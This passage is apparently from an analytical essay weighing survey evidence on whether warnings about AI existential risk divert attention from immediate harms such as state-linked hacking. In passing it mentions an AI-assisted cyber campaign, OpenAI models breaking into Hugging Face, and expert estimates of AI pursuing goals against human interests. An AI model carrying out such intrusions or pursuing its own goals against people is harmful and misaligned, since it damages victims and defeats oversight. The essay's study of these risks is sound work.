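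Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed average ratings.

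| What participants rated | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

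"Not significant" here means that chance could easily explain the result after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Only the 0.42-point fall in Study 2 supports the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. Study 3, which was larger, did not replicate it, and the published p-value suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

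The results are good evidence that reading a few alarming stories does not make people dismiss present harms, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space. Hoes and Gilardi discuss immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, but not state-linked hacking. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

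Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings have failed to keep the public engaged. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when the messages dealt with harms close to daily life, such as losing a job.

### Money, expertise and lawmakers' time

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A grant-maker has a fixed budget and a parliamentary committee has limited time, so either could neglect present harms even if the public cares about them as much as ever.

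*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, mentions discussions of existential risk in the White House and Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. But according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, including cyberattacks.

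To show diversion, someone would have to establish what those politicians would otherwise have discussed. The same is true of funding. Suppose grants for work on present harms rise from $10 million to $15 million while grants for work on existential risk rise from $10 million to $45 million. Work on present harms now gets a quarter of the money instead of half, but it gets $5 million more than before. Whether it lost anything depends on how much it would have received without the alarm about extinction.

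Some money and expertise support work on both AI-enabled cyberattacks and existential risk. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, paid for a report on AI and cyber risk by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026). Anthropic's witness to Congress on the GTG-1002 campaign was the head of its team for testing catastrophic risks. These examples show that the two fields can support each other, but they are too few to show where most of the money or talent goes.

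*Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that the warnings probably did not draw attention and resources away from current harms. Effective altruists have a stake in that answer because their movement treats AI as a leading existential threat. A more convincing test would compare how grants, hiring and hearings on present harms changed after 2023 with how they changed in a similar field that had no extinction debate.

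### Experts who ranked 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the survey that comes closest to comparing the two dangers. Between September and November 2025, the researchers questioned 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, in three rounds. After each round, participants saw one another's answers and reasons and could change their own. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20 per cent took part. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks, so the panel may be more worried than experts in general.

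Participants chose up to three risks they were "most concerned about causing harm over the next 5 years". Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 per cent. But this category also includes biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons, and it covers lone criminals as well as states. Someone who chose it may have been thinking of an engineered pathogen rather than a state cyberattack.

The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. If nobody takes extra precautions, the average estimate was 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and about 17 per cent for AI that pursues its own goals against human interests. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimates fell to 12 and 9 per cent.

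These figures put weapons and cyberattacks slightly ahead, but the difference is weak evidence for a ranking. Experts estimated only the risks they knew about, and 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, compared with 125 for AI with its own goals, so the two averages come partly from different people. The scale also puts extinction in the same top category as a million deaths, so the ratings leave out the main reason for ranking existential risk first.

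### What AI researchers worry about most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much larger group for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. The team at University College London emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses they analysed came from about 4 per cent of those invited.

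O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of researchers included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted the answers into categories. Malicious use accounted for 10.6 per cent of answers, existential risk for 3.4 per cent and security for 1.2 per cent. The team concludes that most researchers see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

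The gap depends partly on how the team sorted the answers, because alignment and control (4 per cent), advanced AI (2 per cent) and human disempowerment (1 per cent) were separate categories. Adding these to existential risk gives up to 10.4 per cent, almost the same as malicious use, although some people worried about alignment were probably not thinking of a catastrophe. The team's definition of malicious use mentions the public and criminals but not governments, so the survey gives no figure for state-linked hacking.

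Respondents also picked possible harms from a list, and their top three were cybercrime, disinformation and the use of data without consent. Members of the British public had chosen the same three in an earlier survey. Few researchers mentioned security when asked for their single greatest worry, but many selected cybercrime from the list. Both results are valid, but a writer could cite the first to show that experts hardly think about hacking, or the second to show that it is a leading concern.

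The survey also took place more than a year before the GTG-1002 campaign and two years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so researchers' views on both dangers may have changed.

An older survey is often cited on the other side. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes this October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. The median answer to a question about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was about 5 per cent. The question did not mention cyberattacks.

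This 5 per cent is a typical estimate of probability, while the 3.4 per cent from London is a share of people, so the similar figures don't show that the surveys agree. Every researcher could believe that extinction has a 5 per cent chance, and almost all of them could still name something else as their main worry.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that the earlier survey treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports similar complaints about the survey's framing and its funding links to effective altruism. However, the journal version of the survey paper found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely that alarmed people dominated the sample, though it does not show that the respondents are good forecasters.

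### Forecasts of large and small disasters

The newest figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with its regular panel in May and June 2026. The respondents were AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The summary does not give their number or the response rate.

In one question, respondents estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The question did not separate attacks by states from attacks by criminals.

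The experts also estimated the chance, by 2050, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 1 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 5 per cent if it progresses rapidly. Such a catastrophe would not necessarily be existential.

The same panel's answers can support either ranking, depending on whether one compares probabilities or expected deaths. The smaller disaster is clearly more likely, but a 62 per cent chance of 50 deaths gives an average of 31 deaths, while a 1 per cent chance of losing a tenth of eight billion people gives an average of eight million. This comparison is crude, because many of the smaller disasters would kill far more than 50 people or would qualify through their cost alone.

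The panel also forecast cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, a figure that largely excludes espionage. The median expert expected these losses to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress, or $70 billion with rapid progress. Many respondents expected fraud and deepfakes to drive the increase.

Medians also hide a lot of disagreement. An earlier paper on the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that roughly half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

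### One person, three rankings

Asking a different question can reverse how people rank the two risks, even if their beliefs stay the same. For example, an official might think that state-linked hackers will almost certainly use AI to do serious damage in the next five years, and that there is a 3 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe.

| Question | Her answer | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
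| Which is more probable? | Hacking | It is already happening |
| Which concerns you more? | Existential catastrophe | It would kill her children |
| Which should get priority in next year's budget? | Hacking | She knows which defences to buy |

She would be counted among those who fear extinction most in a survey with only the second question, but in the opposite group if the survey used either of the other questions instead. Her answer about priority could also change if another department were already paying for the defences.

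Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's third study rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms but gave both about the same impact rating. It is odd to rate the impact of extinction no higher than that of biased software, but the scale may partly explain the result. A respondent who gives job losses a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher.

Some researchers ask separately how likely a risk is and how much it matters. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), 120 AI experts and 400 American voters rated the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios, including misuse and existential risks. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), audience members at a Harvard book talk answered separate questions about how probable an AI catastrophe was and how high a priority preventing it should be. People who attend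 such a talk are not typical of the public, but separate questions can show when someone considers a risk unlikely and still wants governments to act on it.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published survey appears to have asked people to compare state-linked cyberattacks directly with existential risk. The surveys above either combine hacking with other dangers or cover cybercrime, and none polled security professionals as a group. The National Academies' *AI will elevate near-term cybersecurity risks* draws on a consultation with security specialists, who expect AI to favour attackers in the near term and think investment could later shift the advantage to defenders. It is not a poll, however, and doesn't compare hacking with extinction.

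A survey that compared the two risks directly would need to describe both equally precisely, use the same period for each and separate spying from attacks on infrastructure. It would also have to ask the same people about both, since specialists tend to worry about their own subject. Security professionals might rank hacking first because they see it every day, and researchers who study loss of control over AI might rank that first because they work on it.

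RAND's forecasting site has a question about AI cyberattacks attributed to states, but the question does not compare them with existential risk. Its background section repeats Anthropic's disputed estimate of how much of the work AI did in the 2025 campaign, which may influence the forecasts. The answer will depend on credible public reports, so undetected attacks will not count.
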